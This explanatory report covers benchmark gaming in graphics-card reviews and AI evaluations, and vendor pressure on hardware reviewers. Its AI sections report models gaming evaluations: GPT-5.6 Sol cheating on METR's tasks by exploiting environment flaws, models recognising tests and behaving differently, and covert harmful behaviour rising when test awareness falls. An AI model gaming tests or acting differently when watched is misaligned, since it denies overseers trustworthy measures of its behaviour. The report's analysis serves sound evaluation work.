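Graphics cards' speeds are comparable only if the cards are drawing the same thing. In its 2003 audit, Futuremark checked this by comparing Nvidia's rendering of a water scene with those from Microsoft's reference rasterizer and other companies' hardware.

Matching the pictures is harder now that many players use upscaling, in which the card draws a smaller picture and software enlarges it. Nvidia, AMD and Intel each have their own upscaler, and the results look different. Tom's Hardware considers Nvidia's latest version the best, and even better than drawing every pixel normally. The site still leaves upscaling out of its main ranking, because the test would otherwise compare "Nvidia frames" with "AMD frames" and "Intel frames". It also leaves out frame generation, which inserts AI-made frames between the ones the game produced. This raises the frame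 rate but usually makes the game slower to respond to the player.

The drawback of this choice is that the ranking no longer reflects the way many people will use the cards. A card with a low score may run a game well once its owner turns upscaling on. In Tom's Hardware's *The GPU benchmarks hierarchy 2026* (2026), AMD's RX 9070 narrowly beats Nvidia's RTX 5070 in conventional rendering, but the site prefers the RTX 5070 in its buying advice because of Nvidia's upscaling and frame generation. That seems a reasonable way to handle a feature that is useful but hard to score, because the measurements stay comparable and readers can see where the reviewer's judgement comes in.

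### Frame times

Even when nobody cheats, an average frame rate can hide a fault that every player would notice.

A game running at 60 frames per second averages 16.7 milliseconds per frame, but individual frames can take much longer. Reviewers sometimes reported the minimum frame rate as well as the average. TU Wien's *Presenting game benchmark results*, written when testers were using Windows XP, objected that the minimum might reflect only a single frame rather than the rest of the game. It suggested recording how long every frame took, then sorting and plotting the times.

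Scott Wasson brought this kind of analysis into wide use with *Inside the second*, a 2011 article on The Tech Report. According to crookedvulture's Slashdot summary, *FPS Benchmarks No More?*, AMD and Nvidia both conceded that stuttering was a real problem. In a 2013 follow-up, *Inside the second with Nvidia's frame capture tools*, The Tech Report concluded that a higher average frame rate did not necessarily mean smoother play.

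Suppose two cards each draw 3,600 frames in a 60-second test. Card A takes 16.7 milliseconds to draw each frame. Card B freezes once for 200 milliseconds and draws the other 3,599 frames in the remaining 59.8 seconds, at 16.6 milliseconds each.

| Measure | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|
| Average frame rate | 60 fps | 60 fps |
| 99th-percentile frame time | 16.7 ms | 16.6 ms |
| Slowest 1% of frames (36 frames) | 60 fps | 46 fps |
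| Slowest 0.1% of frames (about 4 frames) | 60 fps | 16 fps |
| Longest frame | 16.7 ms | 200 ms |
| Time spent on frames longer than 50 ms | 0 ms | 200 ms |

The average shows no difference. The 99th percentile, the frame time that 99% of frames meet or beat, even makes Card B look slightly better. It excludes the slowest 36 frames, and the freeze is only one of them. CapFrameX's *Explanation of different performance metrics* makes the same point with four half-second freezes, which a 99th percentile can miss although they take up a tenth of the test. Adding up the time spent on very slow frames reveals such freezes.

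The two "slowest frames" rows average the frame times of the slowest 1% and 0.1% of frames and convert each average into a frame rate. Burke, Lathan and Thang (2025), writing for Gamers Nexus, say the channel adopted such figures, known as 1% and 0.1% lows, in 2014. Averaging brings the freeze back into the result, but the 1% figure also includes 35 normal frames, which dilute the freeze's effect. No single number is enough, so careful reviewers also plot the frame times over the whole run.

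Real games behave like Card B. Digital Trends tested Gotham Knights with ray tracing, a demanding way of calculating light, and found that it averaged 60 frames per second but had pauses of well over 100 milliseconds.

The new measurements changed the products as well as the reviews. Smith (2013) reports in *FCAT* that AMD's cards stuttered far more than the company had thought, and that AMD began working on fixes. An engineer writing in NVIDIA's *Analysing Stutter* credits Wasson's article with introducing him to percentiles, and says the company now routinely measures stutter when it tests new games. To improve these results, a vendor had to make its cards run more smoothly, which buyers already wanted.

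### Measuring what reaches the screen

Early frame-time testing relied on FRAPS, a program that recorded when a game sent each frame's finished drawing instructions to the graphics software. The frame still had to pass through the driver and the graphics chip. A queue could hold up to three frames, so frames could enter at an uneven rate and leave at a steady one, or the reverse. FRAPS was especially poor at measuring systems in which two graphics cards shared the work.

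In March 2013 Nvidia released FCAT, a set of tools that measured frames as they left the graphics card for the monitor. According to Smith, a small program adds a coloured bar to the edge of each frame, changing the colour every time. A second computer with a capture card then records the video signal exactly as a monitor would receive it. Another program reads the recording line by line and notes where the colour changes.

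The position of each colour change shows how long a frame was visible. A monitor that refreshes 60 times a second takes 16.7 milliseconds to draw the screen from top to bottom, so a frame whose colour fills a quarter of the lines was on screen for about 4.2 milliseconds. Some frames from paired graphics cards filled only a thin strip. These "runt" frames counted fully towards the average frame rate but were almost useless to the player.

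Nvidia had an interest in this method, because its system for pairing cards looked much better than AMD's when measured this way. PC Perspective's *How Games Work* (2013) disclosed this and explained that Nvidia had written both the program that added the coloured bars and the one that read them. The site had examined the code for more than a year and found nothing unfair. It planned to publish its own analysis scripts, but Nvidia would not release the source code for the bars, citing possible patent and liability problems. AMD's position offers some reassurance, because it had also argued that reviewers should measure at the end of the process, even though the results embarrassed it.

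Hardware capture was expensive and awkward. Guru3D's *An introduction to FCAT benchmarking* put the price of the capture card alone at 1,500 euros, and PC Gamer's *Why Minimum FPS Can Be Misleading* called the system "a pain to use". In 2026 Tom's Hardware records its test runs with FrameView, a free program that Nvidia also makes. Nvidia's announcement, *FrameView Performance and Power Benchmarking App* (Burnes, 2020), presents it as a way to get accurate benchmarks. Reviewers who choose their own games and routes may therefore still depend on a vendor's measuring tools, which is tolerable as long as they can check the readings against another tool.

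Measuring at the screen also misses some jerky movement. A game uses its own clock to decide where each moving object should be. In 2013 PC Perspective quoted Andrew Lauritzen, an Intel engineer, who warned that a delay anywhere between the game and the monitor can disrupt this clock and make movement jerky even if frames arrive evenly.

Burke and colleagues built on work by the engineer Tom Petersen to measure this problem as animation error, the difference between the pace at which the game generated movement and the pace at which the screen showed it. In Far Cry 5, one GTX 1080 Ti had an average error of 0.13 milliseconds per frame, while two working together had 2.31 milliseconds. The pair had a higher average frame rate, and its 1% and 0.1% lows did not indicate a serious problem.

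The testers present the method as exploratory and do not yet know how much error is too much. The method also can't assess AI-generated frames, because they have no position on the game's clock. Measuring those frames may depend partly on Nvidia's cooperation.

### Repeated runs and published set-ups

A small lead may be due to chance. Tom's Hardware runs each test once to warm up the graphics card before recording any results, and checks again if a card finishes behind one that should be slower. For processors, its testers review the automated results by hand and repeat any that seem unusual. Rechecking surprising results catches many mistakes, but testers may not recheck a wrong result that matches their expectations.

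Repeating a test also lets the reviewer estimate its error, which readers need to know to interpret a ranking. In the site's 2026 tests at 1440p, the RTX 5070 Ti averaged 116.8 frames per second and AMD's RX 9070 XT averaged 116.5, a gap of 0.3%. If the tests had the 3% margin of error that Futuremark used in 2003, the cards would be tied. At 4K, they averaged 68.6 and 65.8, a gap of 4.3%, which is more likely to be real.

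Reviewers now publish their test set-ups so that others can look for the cause when results disagree. TechPowerUp's *GPU Test System Update for 2025* (2025) lists the processor, memory timings, Windows version and exact drivers, and says that AMD and a German shop helped the site get a sold-out processor. Gamers Nexus keeps a public record of its current and retired test machines. Tom's Hardware copies one frozen Windows installation to all its AMD processor test machines and another to all its Intel ones, so that an automatic update can't change the results partway through testing.

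Freezing the software means that reviewers can miss updates released during testing. AMD released a new driver when TechPowerUp was halfway through testing its cards. The site kept using the old driver, so its figures were consistent but slightly out of date when it published them.

### What test rotation costs

Testing many games limits the effect of any one game on the average, and regularly replacing some of them keeps the tests relevant. For 2025, TechPowerUp dropped eight games and added nine, for a total of 25. It tried to keep a range of game engines, the software on which studios build games. For example, it replaced Avatar with Star Wars Outlaws, which uses the same engine.

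Testers also leave some popular games off the list because those games are hard to test. TechPowerUp left out Call of Duty because the game forces players to install updates, which can change its performance at any time. Tom's Hardware avoids some processor tests because copy protection may lock out a tester who keeps changing the hardware.

When reviewers change their test suite, their old results become less useful, so they have to test old products again. TechPowerUp retested every existing graphics card for its 2025 suite, with well over 100 tests per card. The 2026 graphics ranking from Tom's Hardware covers 48 cards in 19 tests, and the site had expected the work to take over a month. Its processor tests take 10 to 12 hours per chip for applications and about 10 more for games. The site has two people testing "literally hundreds" of processors, and at that rate 200 would need at least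 4,000 hours of machine time.

No one can keep retesting every old product. Tom's Hardware keeps its earlier graphics results in separate tables that it no longer updates, and says its current processor tests will be the last for some older chips. Readers can still compare those chips with future ones through a product tested on both the current suite and its replacement.

Suppose card B is 1.2 times as fast as card A on the old suite, and card C is 1.25 times as fast as B on the new one. Nobody has tested A and C together, but B links them:

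C ÷ A = (B ÷ A) × (C ÷ B) = 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5

The link adds uncertainty. If each ratio has an error of 3% and the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(3² + 3²) = 4.2%

So C is probably between 1.44 and 1.56 times as fast as A. A third, equally accurate comparison in the chain would raise the error to 5.2%. An unusually slow sample of B would not affect this estimate if it were equally slow on both suites, because it would lower one ratio and raise the other by the same factor.

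The calculation assumes that the two suites measure the same thing, and they may not. The RTX 5070 Ti and RX 9070 XT were level in conventional rendering at 1440p, but the RTX 5070 Ti was 19% faster in games with ray tracing, at 66.2 frames per second against 55.5. If a new suite contains more ray tracing than the old one, linking the two through the Nvidia card will give a different result from linking them through the AMD card. Neither the 3% nor the 4.2% includes this error. Testing several products on both suites would expose it, because the gaps between the products would differ from one suite to the other.

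### Did rotation reduce gaming?

The evidence that rotating tests reduced benchmark gaming is only circumstantial. Changing a test disables tricks that depend on recognising the old version, as Futuremark showed with build 330. But Nvidia's next driver apparently recognised the new build within months, so the effect may not last unless the tester keeps changing the test.

Phones offer some indirect evidence that fixed, famous tests seem to attract manipulation. Phone makers have repeatedly targeted benchmark apps that stay in use for years under the same name. CDRinfo's *UL Delists MediaTek-Powered Phones with Suspect Benchmark Scores* recounts removals from UL's rankings in 2013 and 2018, before the MediaTek case of 2020. Nubia's phones followed in 2026. But manipulation is also easiest to catch in these tests, because the benchmark's maker can build a private copy, so similar tricks in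 commercial games could be just as common and go unnoticed.

Reviewers also had other reasons to rotate their games. TechPowerUp explains its changes by the games' age, popularity and engine, and does not mention cheating. It also discusses future suites on its public forum, where W1zzard's post *GPU Review Test System 2025.2 Games & Planning* announced that DOOM: The Dark Ages would replace DOOM Eternal in the next round. A vendor reading the post would have had time to prepare, although work on a newly released game would also help the people playing it.

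A better test would compare how each vendor's cards perform before and after reviewers change the games. If a vendor had been tuning its drivers mainly for the games reviewers used, its cards should perform worse relative to rivals' cards on newly added games, then recover once its engineers had tuned the drivers for those too. The new games would have to place similar demands on the hardware, because otherwise the different workload could explain the change. Reviewers who retest the same cards on each new suite already have much of the data needed.

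## How are AI benchmarks gamed, and do fresh or secret questions help?

A graphics card has to draw every frame of a game each time someone runs it, but an AI model that saw a question and its answer in training may recall the answer instead of working it out. Developers can also inflate a benchmark score by testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best result, or by choosing test settings that favour their model. The model itself may exploit a flaw in the test, or recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Fresh and secret questions are a good defence against memorised answers but do much less about these other problems.

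### Questions that leak into training

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can happen without any intent to cheat. Developers train models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the solutions. Nvidia's engineers had to write code to recognise 3DMark03, but an AI developer can contaminate a model just by failing to filter its data.

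Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions and has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It gets the memorised fifth right, plus 60% of the rest:

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.68

A weaker model that can solve 30% of the questions and has memorised the same fifth would score 44%. The leak adds 8 points to the stronger model's score and 14 to the weaker one's, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. Contamination therefore distorts comparisons even when every model has memorised the same questions. If only some models have memorised them, it can also change the ranking.

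### Fresh questions

One remedy, used by the public benchmarks LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, is to ask questions written after the developer collected the training data. LiveCodeBench records when each programming problem first appeared, so a tester can leave out any that a model might have seen. If a model does much worse on problems published after its training data ends, it may have memorised older ones, or the newer ones may be harder.

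Testers can keep the exact questions out of a model's training data by using only questions written after that data ends, but they usually have to take the developer's word for the date. The questions also stay fresh only until someone trains the next model, so the benchmark's makers have to keep writing or collecting more.

Rotating questions means testing old AI models again, just as hardware reviewers retest old graphics cards. Reviewers can keep old cards, but an old AI model may no longer be available. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena may have to retire a model when its developer stops offering it through an API.

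Evaluators would need new questions even if nobody cheated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that within years or even months, most AI benchmarks become too easy to separate the best models.

A benchmark with new questions can still be narrow. Ho and colleagues checked how well individual benchmarks predicted METR's estimates of the longest tasks that AI agents can complete. LiveBench, which changes frequently, did worse than guessing the average. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, also did worse than guessing the average, so LiveBench's changes may not be the reason for its poor result.

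### Secret questions

A held-out test is one whose questions developers cannot see. In July 2026 NIST, the American government's standards institute, launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on held-out data. The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that researchers can contribute a dataset to the program and receive the results of leading models on it, while developers can submit a model and learn how it compares with competitors under the same scoring. NIST plans four phases and will accept only a limited number of outside models and tasks in the first. It cautions that results on so few tasks may not predict performance in other uses.

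Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part. The contributed datasets may partly solve this problem if NIST uses them to test models that their developers have not submitted.

Keeping questions secret also stops readers from checking them for mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly will lose marks, and nobody outside the testing organisation can find out why. Developers may also be involved in the secret test, as OpenAI was when it funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

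Questions are also hard to keep secret once they have been used. When an evaluator tests a model through its developer's API, every question reaches the developer's servers. Chatbot Arena's questions were never meant to be secret, but the site is an example of how much a developer can gather this way. Singh and colleagues found that developers who serve their own models can collect all the prompts those models receive. When Singh's team, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, went from one model variant on the site to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

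Evaluators can ask a developer to delete the questions, but then they have to trust the developer to do it. They can instead run the model on their own machines if the developer gives them a copy. Otherwise the safest course is to use each question only once, which is expensive when experts have to write them.

### Altered copies of old questions

Testers can also change the names, numbers or wording of old questions and see whether a model's score falls. This resembles running a benchmark under a false name, and stops a model from getting credit for an answer it has memorised word for word. But the altered question may be harder than the original.

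A control helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a tester alters all 200 questions in a benchmark and gives both versions to a recent model and to an older one, whose training data ends before the benchmark came out:

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Older | 60% | 58% | 2 points |

The older model cannot have memorised the original questions, so its 2-point fall suggests that the altered ones are slightly harder. Memorisation might explain the other 10 points of the recent model's 12-point fall. Futuremark used other companies' graphics cards as the same kind of control in 2003.

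Those 10 points could still be chance. With 200 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points. If the four errors are independent, the difference between the two falls has a standard error of:

√(2.8² + 3.3² + 3.5² + 3.5²) = 6.6 points

A result only one and a half times its standard error is weak evidence. With 2,000 questions, the standard error would be 2.1 points, and the same result would be convincing. A language model can now write thousands of altered questions cheaply, but someone still has to check that each has one correct answer and is about as hard as the original. Once published, the altered questions can also leak into training data.

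### Putting different tests on one scale

Hardware reviewers can link an old test suite to a new one by multiplying speed ratios through a card tested on both. This doesn't work with percentage scores, because a model that scores 90% can't score twice as high.

Ho and colleagues instead estimate the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. They assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

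score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Scores change quickly around that point and slowly near 0% and 100%.

The study put GPT-4 at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5, at its high setting, at 2.65. Here is what the formula predicts for them on three invented benchmarks, each with a steepness of 3:

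| Benchmark difficulty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 85.8% | 99.3% | 13.5 points |
| 2.0 | 23.1% | 87.5% | 64.4 points |
| 3.5 | 0.3% | 7.2% | 6.9 points |

The difference in capability is the same in every row, but only the middle benchmark shows it clearly. The researchers worked backwards from real scores, using a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fitted them best overall.

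Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 scores that testing every model on every benchmark would have produced. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The method can handle the missing scores as long as the benchmarks have enough models in common. If one group of models had taken only old tests and another only new ones, adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty in one group would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the data could not show which group was better. Evaluators who change their tests therefore need to run some of the same models on both the old and new versions.

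The study's capability estimates matched METR's task-length estimates well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. The median R² for the individual benchmarks that could be checked was 0.62. The research group Epoch AI uses the method in an index it keeps updating. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, paid for the study, but the code is public and others can rerun it.

The method's main assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability, which the researchers acknowledge is not true. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better. A link between two benchmarks can therefore depend on which models connect them, as it can with graphics cards.

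The calculation does not remove contamination either. A leak in one benchmark might produce a surprisingly high score there, but so would real skill at that kind of task. If many benchmarks leaked, the model's estimated capability would rise.

### The best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena has always had a steady supply of fresh questions from its visitors, who type anything they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry statistical model, in which the chance that one AI model beats another depends on the difference between their ratings. Not every pair of models has to be compared directly, as long as enough comparisons connect them all.

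Singh and colleagues combined data on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let a few developers test unreleased variants under false names and publish only the one they preferred. From January to March 2025, they identified 27 such variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

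The team entered two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B to see how much luck could affect the scores. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. A developer that withdrew the lower-scoring copy would have gained several places without improving the model.

The uncertainty on each score was about 21 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, as is usual, the standard deviation of the noise is about 21 ÷ 1.96 = 10.7 points. The expected gain from entering several equally good variants and keeping the best follows from this, assuming that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution:

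| Equally good variants | Expected best, in standard deviations above the true level | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 21 |

A rough way to check the figure for 27 is to find the level that the best score has an even chance of exceeding. All 27 scores then have a 0.5 probability of falling below that level together, so each must have a probability of 0.5^(1/27), or about 0.975, of falling below it. That level is about 1.95 standard deviations above the true rating. The average best score is slightly higher because luck occasionally pushes the best score far above this level.

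With noise of this size, the best score among 27 identical variants would be about 21 points too high on average. Meta's entries may have had less noise, since four times as many votes would halve it. The variants also presumably differed in quality, so choosing the best would have brought a real improvement as well as luck. For example, if their true ratings had a standard deviation of 15 points, the highest score would on average be 37 points above the group's mean, and about a third of that would be luck.

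Discarding the earlier votes and holding a new round on the chosen variant would remove the part of its score that came from luck. Singh and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, that the site publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. They accept that private testing before a release has legitimate uses.

They also simulated the advantage, but they report conflicting results. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from twenty. The live experiment is better evidence. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them.

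Cohere competes on Chatbot Arena, and the study grew out of its complaint that one of its models was shown too rarely. In December 2024 the organisers published a policy promising consistent sampling. The researchers still found that on some days OpenAI and Google models took part in up to 34% of contests, while the highest share for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Cohere's stake in the rankings is a reason to check these findings, but it does not explain why two identical models received different scores.

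The model listed on a leaderboard may also differ from the one customers can use. Singh and colleagues warn that Chatbot Arena does not guarantee that the two are the same, and cite the dispute over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

Developers can prepare for a stream of fresh questions if they know what the questions are usually like. Researchers trained models with different proportions of Chatbot Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar questions. Raising the proportion from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. This is closer to tuning a graphics driver for reviewers' favorite games than to contamination in the strict sense, because the models need not have seen the test questions.

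### Favourable settings

A developer can raise a score by giving the model more time, better tools or more attempts, without changing the model or the questions. UK AISI's hacking tests showed how much a larger token budget can help.

The number of attempts has a particularly large effect. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 40% of the time. If it may try five times and the tester counts any success, its expected score is:

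1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%

The 40% score with one attempt and the 92% score with five are both accurate. The first is how often a user can expect the model to be right, and the second is useful if the user can recognise a correct answer among five. Comparing models this way is misleading when a developer reports its own model's score with five attempts and a rival's with one.

Ho and colleagues found that scores collected from outside sources generally came from set-ups that varied between models. Held-out questions don't fix this, so the evaluator has to use the same settings for every model or publish the differences.

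### A score that METR could not settle

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. But the model repeatedly cheated by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using prohibited methods. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same surrounding software.

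The estimate depended mainly on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR usually counts such attempts as failures, but this may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for skills the test was not meant to measure. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors at software and research.

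Unlike the driver scandals, this cheating didn't require a vendor to plan it. METR thinks prompts and exact task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so different evaluators may get different rates from the same model. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting rates as minimum estimates, because the monitor can miss cases.

Secret questions would not have solved METR's problem, because a model can exploit a badly built test the first time it sees one. Evaluators have to fix the test, check how the model reached its answers as well as whether they were right, and report how their treatment of cheating affects the result.

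### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it thinks it is being tested. The ability to recognize a test is called evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that help people monitor AI systems were weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

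That figure does not measure how often the model reached the right conclusion or changed its behaviour. It would also help to know how often the model raises the same question in ordinary work, since a model that flagged every task as a possible test could reach 96% without being able to distinguish tests from real use.

Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal states to look for a connection between the model's awareness of being tested and its behaviour. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the tools linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic does not report the size or direction of the effect. The complaint is reasonable because without that information nobody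 can tell whether the test results are too good or too bad.

How often models mention being tested is a poor measure of how often they recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Forkast reports that in tests by the evaluator Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise tests less often, or it may just mention them less.

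Some experiments have changed what models believe about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one task. Fable 5.2 had also seemed honest on peralice's wider benchmark, with almost no cheating in most of the tests, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws.

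In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The agents had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the agent's success rate in opposite directions.

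The two experiments may be more consistent than they appear. The line that made Fable 5.2 more honest stated that the benchmark measured behaviour, so it revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. But the experiments used different models and tasks, so this is only a possible explanation.

Evaluation awareness does not always make a model look safer. All six of OpenAI's models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by an Apollo Research scientist (Hobbhahn, 2025), described the opposite effect. Reducing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, which suggests that the original test had made the model look safer than it was. An evaluator therefore can't correct for awareness by simply lowering every safety score.

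### Why a disguise may fail

Renaming Quake III exposed ATI's driver because the driver looked for the program's name, which didn't affect the work the graphics card had to do. A language model can recognize a test without a fixed name, because it can infer the test's purpose from the content. For example, an evaluator might want to know whether an agent will use a password that it finds but has no permission to use. The evaluator can change the names of the company and the files, and remove every mention of testing. But the test still needs a password within reach and a reason to use it. Those may give the test away, but the evaluator can't remove them because without them there would be nothing to measure.

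Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that hiding the word "evaluation" will achieve little if the agent still guesses that it is being tested. A failed disguise can also give false reassurance. When a phone gets the same score on a public benchmark and a private copy, a tester can be fairly confident that it treats both like ordinary software, but a model that behaves the same way in two versions of a test may have recognised both as tests.

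Building tests from real use is more promising. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and seeing how an unreleased model responds. Such a test should be much harder to distinguish from ordinary use than an invented scenario. However, rare dangers may not appear in the sample, and outside evaluators can use the method only if they have suitable conversations. Developers hold most of those, and sharing them raises privacy problems even with names removed.

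## How have hardware vendors used samples, embargoes and contracts to influence reviews?

Hardware vendors have gamed benchmarks, and they have also used their control over early samples to influence reviews. Most of the cases below involve Nvidia. *Nvidia's RTX 5060 review debacle should be a wake-up call for gamers* (Hollister, 2025) puts Nvidia's share of the graphics card market at 90%, so a reviewer who loses access to the company can't simply cover other vendors instead.

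### From the first contract to launch day

A graphics card launch usually goes like this:

1. The vendor asks reviewers to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep what it tells them secret until an agreed time.
2. It briefs those who have signed. Then it sends them a card, or one of its board makers does. Board makers are companies such as Asus and MSI that build cards around Nvidia's or AMD's chips.
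3. It supplies a press driver and a reviewer's guide, which suggests games and settings that suit the card.
4. The reviewers test the card, and the vendor asks how they are getting on and offers help with odd results.
5. The embargo lifts, everyone publishes at once, and the card goes on sale then or soon afterwards.

Most of these practices need not affect what a review says. According to TechPowerUp's *Revised NVIDIA Reviewers NDA Raises Eyebrows* (2018), reviewers sign dozens of NDAs a year, some for products as minor as thermal paste. The site has often ignored Nvidia's questions during testing and treats the reviewer's guide as a suggestion.

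A reviewer without an early sample has few ways to catch up. Shops usually receive a new card only a couple of days before they may sell it, which leaves too little time for a full set of tests. By the time the reviewer has bought and tested one, most interested readers already know about the card and are less likely to read another review. TechPowerUp says publications get far more readers on launch day than weeks later. The delay therefore reduces the reviewer's income and influence, and a critical review comes too late for people who have already bought the card.

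### Hardware Unboxed, December 2020

On 11 December 2020 the YouTube channel Hardware Unboxed, run by Steve Walton and Tim Schiesser, announced that Nvidia would no longer send it Founders Edition graphics cards, which Nvidia sells under its own name. The dispute was about ray tracing, which Nvidia had built its recent cards around and wanted reviewers to give more weight. Most games then used only rasterization, a faster method that projects the objects in a scene onto the screen and approximates the lighting.

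In the email, Bryan Del Rizzo, who handled public relations for Nvidia's GeForce cards, complained that the channel's reviews continued to "focus singularly on rasterization performance" and largely discounted Nvidia's other technologies. In the transcript published by SweClockers, he wrote that Nvidia was sending its cards to outlets that "recognize the changing landscape of gaming". He also wrote that customers, unlike reviewers, do not get free graphics cards. He said Nvidia would reconsider "should your editorial direction change."

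Nvidia still offered Walton and Schiesser drivers and press materials before launches, and Del Rizzo encouraged them to get cards from board makers. They could probably have kept publishing many of their reviews on launch day. But Nvidia made clear in the email that it would consider restoring the samples if the channel changed what it covered, so any later increase in its ray tracing coverage would have looked like a concession.

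*The ugly side of Nvidia*, by Lal and Franco, defended the channel's choice of tests by pointing out that 99% of games on Steam, a large online games shop, used only rasterization. Lal and Franco were not neutral, because their site, TechSpot, publishes written versions of the channel's reviews. In the comments on Slashdot's *NVIDIA Apologizes, 'Walks Back' Threat to Withhold GPUs From Reviewer*, one reader objected that most games on Steam are not worth counting and that many of the year's big releases supported ray tracing. Another replied that only 24 games in total supported it.

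Neither count measures how much time people spent playing games with ray tracing, which would be more useful to a buyer. Reasonable reviewers could weigh the feature differently, and Nvidia could have argued its case in public. Nvidia also overstated its complaint. Lal and Franco noticed that Nvidia's website was advertising DLSS, the company's upscaling software, with a quotation from Hardware Unboxed, "Extremely impressive".

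Other reviewers reacted quickly. Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA u-turns on its decision to block Hardware Unboxed* (2020) reports that Linus Sebastian read the email aloud on his popular YouTube programme, the WAN Show. Gamers Nexus pointed out that viewers would now suspect any reviewer who covered ray tracing of giving in to Nvidia. Such suspicion harmed the company, because praise from reviewers does little to persuade readers who think it was forced.

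On 12 December, the day after the announcement, Hardware Unboxed reported that Nvidia had apologised and "walked everything back". Lal and Franco believe it would not have done so without the support of prominent figures such as Sebastian. The timing is consistent with this, since nothing else about the dispute had changed in a day.

In an earlier complaint, from 2010, the review site Hardware Secrets said that Nvidia had stopped sending it products and answering its emails after objecting that a review left out CUDA and PhysX. CUDA lets programs use a graphics chip for general calculation, and PhysX simulates moving objects in games. SemiAccurate's *How Nvidia blacklists sites like Hardware Secrets* (2010) accused the company of trying to get critical reviews changed. SemiAccurate was openly hostile to Nvidia, and Hardware Secrets was describing its own quarrel, so this case is less certain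 than one with a published email. Still, it closely resembles the ray tracing complaint, because in both cases Nvidia wanted more attention for features that its rivals lacked or did less well.

### The agreement heise would not sign

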